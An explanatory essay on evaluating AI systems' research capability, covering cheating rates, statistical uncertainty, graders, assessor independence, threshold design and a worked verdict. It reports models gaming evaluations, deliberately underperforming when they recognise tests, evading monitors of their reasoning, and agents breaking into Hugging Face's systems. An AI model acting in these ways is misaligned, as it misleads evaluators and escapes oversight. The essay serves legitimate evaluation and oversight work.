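METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This judgement seems sensible, but it covers only one model and relies on the long-term trend from other models and on additional benchmark scores that OpenAI itself supplied.

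An assessor who finds cheating should fix the loophole, state the rule more clearly and run the same task again to see whether the agent can do the work honestly. If there is no time for new runs, the assessor should publish all three values without favouring one. Keeping the answers and the scoring program on a separate computer prevents many of the problems.

Cheating rates now differ widely between models. The start-up Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ranking that counts cheating as success could therefore put a model that is worse at research first.

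A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the assessor can see what the model is doing. METR said in June that it might become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The 0.8 per cent figure may still be right, but this finding means that an assessor should examine the agent's actions and files as well as its reasoning.

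### Chance and human baselines

Luck can raise or lower a score. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that 12 hours was twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell how much of the apparent acceleration was real. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

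Evaluators can distinguish a small improvement from random variation only by running the finished program repeatedly. In METR's test of expenditure horizons, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the training program, but their gains turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Yet just 16 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

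The human baseline can also be wrong. Witkin argues that METR based its task lengths on a very small and biased sample of people. If a specialist would need only half as long as the people METR timed, a reported 12-hour horizon should be 6 hours. An assessor should therefore recruit people who do this kind of work for a living, pay them for good results and report how many took part.

### Models that recognise a test

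A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual or deliberately do worse than it can. Deliberate underperformance is the greater concern in a capability assessment because it could keep a model's score below a threshold that its real ability exceeds.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. But neither observation shows how much recognition changes scores, since a model could recognise every test and still do its best. To estimate the effect, an assessor has to compare scores on matched tasks, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary work. If the model solves 60 per cent of the ordinary-looking tasks and 45 per cent of the test-like ones, the assessor should not use the lower figure to decide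 whether it has crossed a threshold.

An unexpected drop in scores can be another sign of deliberate underperformance. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi raised this as a possible worry. The drop could also be due to chance, or to OpenAI's changes to which high-risk requests the model refuses. A small decline on one test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

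METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model also increased METR's confidence. Such a review is weaker evidence when a model can sometimes hide things from the people or programs reading its reasoning. Until assessors have better evidence, they should treat a low score from a model that often recognises tests as a minimum estimate of its capability.

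### Graders

Grading errors can raise or lower a score. Models are cheap graders and may do well when the rubric is specific, as GPT-6 Astra did when it checked whether papers had met their stated goals. They are less reliable at judging the quality of an argument. Newsroom America reports that models did not match human performance on a new METR task that involved scoring philosophical arguments. Such a grader might reward a well-written research paper whose conclusion does not follow.

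Simple agreement rates can hide serious mistakes. Suppose experts accept 10 of 100 papers and a model also accepts 10, but only five are the same. Their decisions match on 90 papers, but half of the model's acceptances are wrong. The assessor should report how many bad papers the model accepted and how many good ones it rejected.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a model can't be expected to match all of them. When pairs of reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study classified the same 46 benchmarks, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means they would give the same answer about 76 per cent of the time. At least two experts should therefore grade each sample independently, and the assessor should compare the model's disagreements with the experts to the experts' disagreements with each other.

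Reviewers who know that an AI system wrote a paper may mark it down because they distrust AI, or be too generous because they are impressed that it could write a paper at all. An assessor can measure this bias by randomly splitting reviewers into two groups, giving both the same papers, and telling only one group who wrote them. In an ordinary assessment, it is better to tell no reviewers who wrote the papers and to include some by people. Reviewers may still recognise an AI system's style, so the assessor should ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each paper. If half the papers are by people and reviewers guess correctly about half the time, they could not tell the two kinds apart.

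### Assessors with a commercial interest

A developer has a reason to find its model safe when it wants to release it and capable when it wants to impress investors, which can bias its results in either direction. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning of what can happen when a company controls the evidence about its own product.

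Outside assessors reduce this problem, but the terms of their access can limit what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

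METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. The evaluation was not meant to show whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so a company that cited it for that purpose would overstate it.

METR obtained better terms for its later study of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any private information, but METR could say that Anthropic had removed it and whether the findings depended on it. The full report ran to about 100 pages and drew on about 15 interviews, according to thezvi. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, although they still have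 to trust METR about the missing evidence.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. It has developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it assesses. Nvidia's models were among the worst in its results on cheating, which is some evidence that the relationship did not lead to favourable treatment.

### What a report should disclose

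McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to write a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and expect it to be fairly easy to extend to other fields. The standard covers how clearly a developer reports a test, so a report could fully meet it and still describe a poor test. An assessor therefore also needs questions about construct validity, such as those Bean and colleagues provide.

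Some details could help a criminal or reveal the private questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The same arrangement would work for private questions and trade secrets.

The checklist below adapts both sets of recommendations to research ability and adds entries on cheating, test recognition and independence. If a report omits the budget, the treatment of cheating or the terms of outside access, readers can't tell whether its score is likely to be too high or too low.

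| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability and fields tested, what the test leaves out, and why the tasks represent research |
| Decision rule | Which results would show that the model has the ability or lacks it, and whether the assessor fixed them in advance |
| Tasks | How many there are, where they came from, how the assessor chose them, and one example with a model's answer |
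| Model | The exact version, and which safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | Instructions, tools, budget and number of attempts, and how the score changed as these increased |
| Contamination | When the training data ended, who has seen the questions, what the agent could look up, and results on unseen questions |
| Cheating | The definition, the number of runs affected, and the score under each way of counting them |
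| Test recognition | How often the model seemed to recognise a test, and any difference in score on ordinary-looking tasks |
| Grading | Who or what graded the work, what the graders knew about its author, and how often they disagreed with experts and one another |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs, the average and best results, and intervals for the main scores |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how the assessor recruited and paid them, and what time and tools they had |
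| Independence | Who paid, how long outsiders had access, who could edit or block the text, and which conclusions depend on missing evidence |
| Interpretation | How long the assessor had to study the results before release, what the assessor expects of the next models, and who disagreed with the conclusions |

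## Setting a threshold and reaching a verdict

Even with a complete report, someone still has to decide whether the system has crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Before seeing any scores, the assessor should write down the threshold and which results would put a system above or below it. Otherwise people will be tempted to move the threshold when a valuable model comes close to it.

### What the threshold should count

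A substitution threshold is met when a system could replace a team. In Karnofsky's version, the system can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company, or something equivalent, at a similar total cost. An assessor can compare the system's work with a real team's past projects before the system has changed anything in the outside world. The drawback is that AI may not develop the same mix of skills as people. Karnofsky points out that systems might instead gain different abilities that complement human researchers' and speed up research just as much. For example, a system that could never replace a team of chemists might still let them do five years' work in one.

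An acceleration threshold covers such a system because it depends only on how fast the field moves, whatever mix of people and software is responsible. It is also closest to the underlying worry that technology will change faster than governments can respond. But the assessor has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI. In a field with long, unavoidable waits, a system could do all the thinking without doubling the pace. And if nobody has used the system yet, the assessor can only forecast its effect.

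An uplift threshold specifies an actor and what the system would let that actor do. One of Karnofsky's thresholds is AI that would let several moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical or biological weapons at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could in 2023. This ties the ability to a particular harm, and an assessor can measure it in a controlled trial. To estimate the effect of AI that doesn't exist yet, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert advise some of the participants remotely, as a future system might. If the advice barely helps them, an equally capable AI system probably won't help much either. But each kind of actor needs a separate trial, because a result for graduate students is weak evidence about a defence ministry.

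A developer could also agree to act when a system achieves something specific, such as designing a battery electrolyte that costs 30 per cent less and that two outside laboratories can reproduce. Anyone can check whether this has happened. But one success may be luck, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can do so by never attempting the task.

Substitution is probably the best main threshold for broad research capability, because an assessor can test it field by field. Acceleration is a useful backup for systems with an unfamiliar mix of skills. Uplift suits the few fields, such as weapons research, where the assessor knows which actors to worry about. Specific achievements work better as a reason to test further than as a threshold.

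### Baseline, number, duration and cost

Karnofsky would compare the pace of AI progress with that of 2022 to 2024, a period with good data. A fixed baseline like this makes gradual change visible. Developers often take a quicker approach and compare a new model with an earlier one they have already judged safe enough to release, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This approach can miss small steps that add up. If each new model makes a team 1.2 times as productive as the last one did, five models make it about 2.5 times as productive, even though no single step looks alarming.

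A fixed baseline gets harder to measure against over time. In a few years, hardly anyone in a battery laboratory may remember how long projects took without AI, so laboratories should record those times now.

Any threshold is open to dispute when the estimate falls close to it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less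 than two".

A threshold should therefore include a rule for uncertainty. METR's later estimate of the acceleration in Anthropic's model scores was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that must act when the best estimate reaches two would not have to act yet, but one that must act unless the whole interval is below two would. The second rule makes sense for inexpensive safeguards, such as better logging. A long halt to development should probably require a best estimate above two.

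Requiring the acceleration to last for some time prevents one good year from triggering the threshold, but it also delays the verdict. If a field is moving at twice its normal speed and the assessor takes a year to confirm this, the field will have made two years' worth of normal progress in the meantime.

Cost limits also need a date. A system that costs eight times as much as a human team is not a practical replacement for most companies. If its price halves every year, it will cost the same as the team in three years. The assessor should report what the system can do regardless of price, then say when it might become affordable.

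### Why one line is hard to draw

AI's abilities grow unevenly across fields. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that AI has advanced fastest in cybersecurity because the work happens online and training favours skills that are easy to check. A system might match expert teams in every computing field years before it matched them in immunology. A threshold that required ability in most fields would give no warning during those years.

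The harm also depends on the user. In 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 produced viable viruses. The work took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS therefore doubts that such AI brings a novice much closer to making a weapon, but thinks it may strengthen a laboratory that already has the people and equipment. A single score for the models could not reflect both conclusions.

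Benefits and risks often come from the same ability. After AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. A safeguard that kept capable models from everyone would have slowed the defenders too.

The clearest evidence comes late. Zinner notes that on 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, the company added that this had already happened to it. Forecasts could give earlier warning, but recent ones have been too low. According to thezvi, METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

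### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was its threshold at the time. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder, and it relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

One reason was that the tests had become too easy for the model. In one test, it had to speed up a piece of low-level computing code. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the decision, reports that with one experimental set of tools the code ran 427 times as fast. Anthropic's documentation associated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. The result did not settle the matter, because speeding up code is only a small part of a researcher's job.

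Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to SmarterX, none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it could work by itself for days but could not manage week-long tasks. They also reported that it had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with an average of 152 per cent.

The respondents unanimously answered no on substitution, but their average reported gain of 152 per cent means that they felt about 2.5 times as productive. If Anthropic had set its threshold at doubled productivity, the average gain would have met it. If only one person reported a gain of 700 per cent, the other 15 still averaged about 115 per cent, which is also above that threshold.

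A yes-or-no question also discards a lot of information. Sixteen people who each saw a 20 per cent chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would all have answered no. A better survey would ask each person for a probability, collect the answers separately and include researchers who don't work for the developer.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company did so with noticeably less conviction, and that its best task-based tests had saturated.

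### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky's remedy is to design the threshold together with a limit evaluation, the hardest test that anyone could run within a year or so. For broad research capability, an assessor might give the system a year, a budget and technicians in each of six fields, then ask outside laboratories whether its results match those of leading teams.

Few assessors would run a limit evaluation, so its main use is in designing cheaper tests. Each of these should measure an ability the system would need to pass the limit evaluation, so that failing the cheaper test is strong evidence that the system would fail the limit evaluation too. For example, a system that can't tell whether a battery failed because of a leaking seal or bad chemistry would probably fail a year-long battery project.

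A system that passed a limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability, because a controlled test is not the real world, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the system has the ability, and introduce costly safeguards if necessary.

One weakness is that a developer may release several new models before a year-long test of the first one ends. Another is that people can be wrong about which skills are essential. A system that can't diagnose a leaking seal might still succeed by building a hundred cells and ignoring the ones that fail.

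Failing a hard test also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because tests show only the minimum it can do. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, developers therefore know that their protections must cover more than the abilities they have seen, but they don't know how much more.

### Earlier warnings

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, proposes watching for the smaller abilities a model must have before it can take a dangerous action. Its paper *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these "but for" skills. Developers would arrange them on a scale from basic abilities up to the danger threshold.

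For battery research, the scale might run like this:

1. Read the data from a test cell correctly.
2. Explain why an experiment failed.
3. Choose a useful next experiment.
4. Direct a research programme for several months.

A developer that saw a model reach the third step could prepare safeguards before it reached the fourth. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) applies this idea to what developers should disclose before they release a model. Apollo Research wants developers to tell government AI institutes about such skills as soon as they find them, and the institutes to alert one another.

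The approach works only if models acquire the skills in roughly the expected order. AI systems have already solved open problems in mathematics while making research decisions that a good doctoral student would have avoided, so the order may be quite different from the human one. A person or an ordinary program can also supply a skill that a model lacks. Apollo Research's illustration covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, so someone would still have to develop a scale for research. An assessor could check that scale on several generations of past models. If they often reached the fourth step before the second, the scale would be of little use as a warning.

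Another option is to set a threshold at a lower level of the same ability. METR's template policy for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier has a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard" thresholds, followed by hazardous levels that can require a halt.

The faster ability grows, the further below the dangerous level a warning threshold should be. Suppose the length of task that systems can complete doubles every four months. The assessor tests every six months, and the safeguards take two months to introduce. Task length could grow fourfold in those eight months, so a developer worried about 160-hour tasks needs a warning at 40 hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, the developer would need a warning at 10 hours.

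Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer of this kind. In October 2024 the company said that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It used observation and rough predictions instead. Low warning levels also cause more false alarms, and a developer that has dealt with several may take later warnings less seriously.

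### Written arguments in place of scores

When tests are no longer conclusive, a developer can write a safety case, as Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) propose for scheming. The developer does not have to prove that a model lacks an ability if the safety case shows that the model would be safe even with that ability.

When a model is close to a threshold, it is sensible to do the safety work the threshold requires, because the work then gets done whichever side the model is on. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6. The model was below the threshold that required a sabotage report, but Anthropic wrote one anyway to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of the model's abilities.

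Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, though the report lists among its limitations that these abilities might be stronger than the company believes. Dividing the argument helps readers see where it could fail. If a conclusion depended on five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true, there would be a 59 per cent chance that all five were true.

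Someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research "in any domain". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Such criticism can improve an argument, and METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

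Anthropic's sabotage report also leaves out threats in which harmful human actions play a central role, such as a state using an obedient system to develop weapons. A safety case for broad research capability therefore needs claims about who can use the system, in which fields, and what physical limits they would still face. For each claim, the developer should say what evidence would change its mind.

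### Whether the system removes a constraint on harm

CSIS proposes counting an ability as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The danger is significant if more people can then cause the harm, or can cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of detection.

CSIS compares an actor's progress toward a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder to a gate. The rungs are the resources the actor needs, and the gate is the point at which the outcome becomes feasible. A state may already have most of these resources while a novice has almost none, so the same AI system can make the outcome feasible for the state but leave the novice far short of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar method, in which developers test for the skills that experts consider bottlenecks.

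CSIS lists six things to establish. The table applies them to a hypothetical small state that wants longer-range drones and has access to a system that excels at battery research.

| What to establish | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome | A fleet of attack drones with twice the present range |
| The actor and what it already has | A state with money, engineers and a drone factory, but few battery specialists |
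| The constraint that AI weakens | The shortage of specialists |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise | A suitable battery in two years instead of six |
| What still limits the actor | Equipment for mass-producing cells, which it has to import |
| Any help for defenders | The same batteries would keep patrol drones in the air for longer |

The system weakens a constraint, but the imported equipment still limits the state. Export controls on that equipment might therefore do more good than restricting battery research for everyone. This fits CSIS's advice to aim safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening.

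CSIS's test works less well for broad research capability than for a single weapon, because the assessor has to think of the path to harm in advance. A system that can do research in forty fields may open paths that nobody has listed. The assessor may also not know what a secret programme already has. A system that removes one of two constraints may look harmless until another system removes the other. The test is therefore more useful for choosing safeguards than for deciding whether a system has broad research capability.

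### An illustrative verdict

The figures in this example are invented. An assessor decides that a system reaches the threshold in a field if it can complete at least 10 per cent of whole projects as well as an expert team could, at the same cost. The system reaches the threshold for broad research capability if it does this in at least four of six fields.

The assessor also writes down what each verdict means. "Reached" means that a system with a true success rate below 10 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of scoring at least as high as the tested system. "Not reached" means that a system with a true success rate of 10 per cent or more would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of scoring as low or lower. For any other result, the verdict is "cannot be ruled out".

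In batteries, the assessor starts with short tasks for each stage of research:

| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Decide and design | 0.9 |
| Build and run | 0.8 |
| Analyse and check | 0.5 |
| Scale up | 0.7 |

The average is 0.725, which makes the system look as if it could complete nearly three-quarters of projects. But a project succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages are independent, the success rate for whole projects is:

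> 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25

However, the stages may not be independent, so we can only infer from the stage scores that the system would complete between 0 and 50 per cent of projects. If its failures all fall on the same difficult projects, it could complete 50 per cent, the success rate for its weakest stage. If they fall on different projects, it might complete none, because the four failure rates add up to 110 per cent.

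The assessor then gives the system 15 whole battery projects, and it fails them all. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 15 failures in a row is (1 − p)^15. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system exactly at the 10 per cent threshold would fail all 15 projects about one time in five. The verdict for batteries is "cannot be ruled out", even though the system failed every project.

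More trials would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate to be ruled out falls. If every trial fails, it takes 29 trials to rule out a rate of 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, 59 to rule out 5 per cent and 299 to rule out 1 per cent. An assessor who can run only 15 projects should know before starting that a verdict of "not reached" is impossible at this threshold and confidence level. At 80 per cent confidence, 15 failures would lower the upper limit on the success rate to about 10 per cent, but the assessor would have to accept a much greater chance of wrongly clearing a system.

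The 15 failures also cast doubt on the 25 per cent success rate estimated from the separate stages. A system with that rate would fail all 15 projects only about 1 per cent of the time. Whole projects are probably harder because the system has to build on its own earlier mistakes, whereas each short task starts with clean material.

These calculations assume that the projects are independent. If all 15 failed because the system couldn't open the same data file, they provide little more evidence than a single trial. The 18 per cent limit also accounts only for chance, and better instructions or a larger budget might raise the true success rate above it.

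The assessor runs 15 projects in each of the other fields too:

| Field | Successes out of 15 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | Reached |
| AI research | 6 | Reached |
| Surveillance | 5 | Reached |
| Robotics | 2 | Cannot be ruled out |
| Batteries | 0 | Cannot be ruled out |
| Immunology | 0 | Cannot be ruled out |

The system has reached the threshold in three fields and needs four. Any of the other three fields could be the fourth, so the overall verdict is "cannot be ruled out". The system succeeded in 24 of 90 projects. That average of 27 per cent is well above 10 per cent, but it hides the fact that nearly all the successes came from work on computers.

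Robotics is the best field to test further, because two successes suggest that the system may be close to the threshold and the assessor can run some of the work in simulation. Five successes in another 15 projects would make seven out of 30, enough for a verdict of "reached" in robotics and therefore overall. The assessor should fix the number of extra projects in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks right has a good chance of getting the verdict they wanted.

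### The cost of each mistake

"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence. What the developer should do about it also depends on what each mistake would cost. Following Karnofsky's principle that a safeguard should prevent more expected damage than it costs, the developer should adopt one when:

> chance that the system has the ability × damage the safeguard would then prevent > cost of the safeguard

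The chance in this formula is a judgement about the whole system, not the 18 per cent from the battery trials, which is the highest success rate that fits the results in one field.

Suppose the assessor puts the chance that the system has the ability at 15 per cent. If it does, tighter security against theft would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, at a cost of $200 million. The expected benefit is $1.5 billion, so the security is worth having, as it would be at any chance above 2 per cent. A year-long halt would cost $5 billion and, if the system has the ability, prevent $20 billion of expected damage. Its expected benefit is $3 billion, so it is not justified unless the chance rises above 25 per cent.

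The damage figures are the weakest part of this calculation. Karnofsky said in 2024 that nobody had published an in-depth analysis of how any of the threats he discussed might unfold. The assessor should therefore try a wide range of figures. If each safeguard would prevent between $5 billion and $100 billion in damage, the security is worth having across that whole range. The halt is a bad decision at the low end, where its expected benefit is $750 million, and a very good one at the high end, where the benefit is $15 billion.

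Wrongly delaying a system is also easier to reverse than wrongly clearing it. If a developer wrongly clears a system and a state steals it, nobody can take it back. A developer that wrongly delays a system can release it a few weeks later, although patients waiting for a drug may have lost time they can't recover, and a less careful rival may have moved ahead. Better security may partly make up for this. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that postponing its next model had helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

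For the system in the example, the assessor could write:

> The system has reached the threshold in mathematics, AI research and surveillance. The tests cannot rule out that it has also done so in robotics, batteries or immunology, so they cannot rule out broad research and development capability. The developer should protect the model against theft as if it had this capability. The evidence does not yet justify a halt, unless the developer accepts the higher estimates of damage. The assessor will run 15 more robotics projects within three months. This verdict lapses if the developer retrains the model, gives it substantially better tools or raises its budget.
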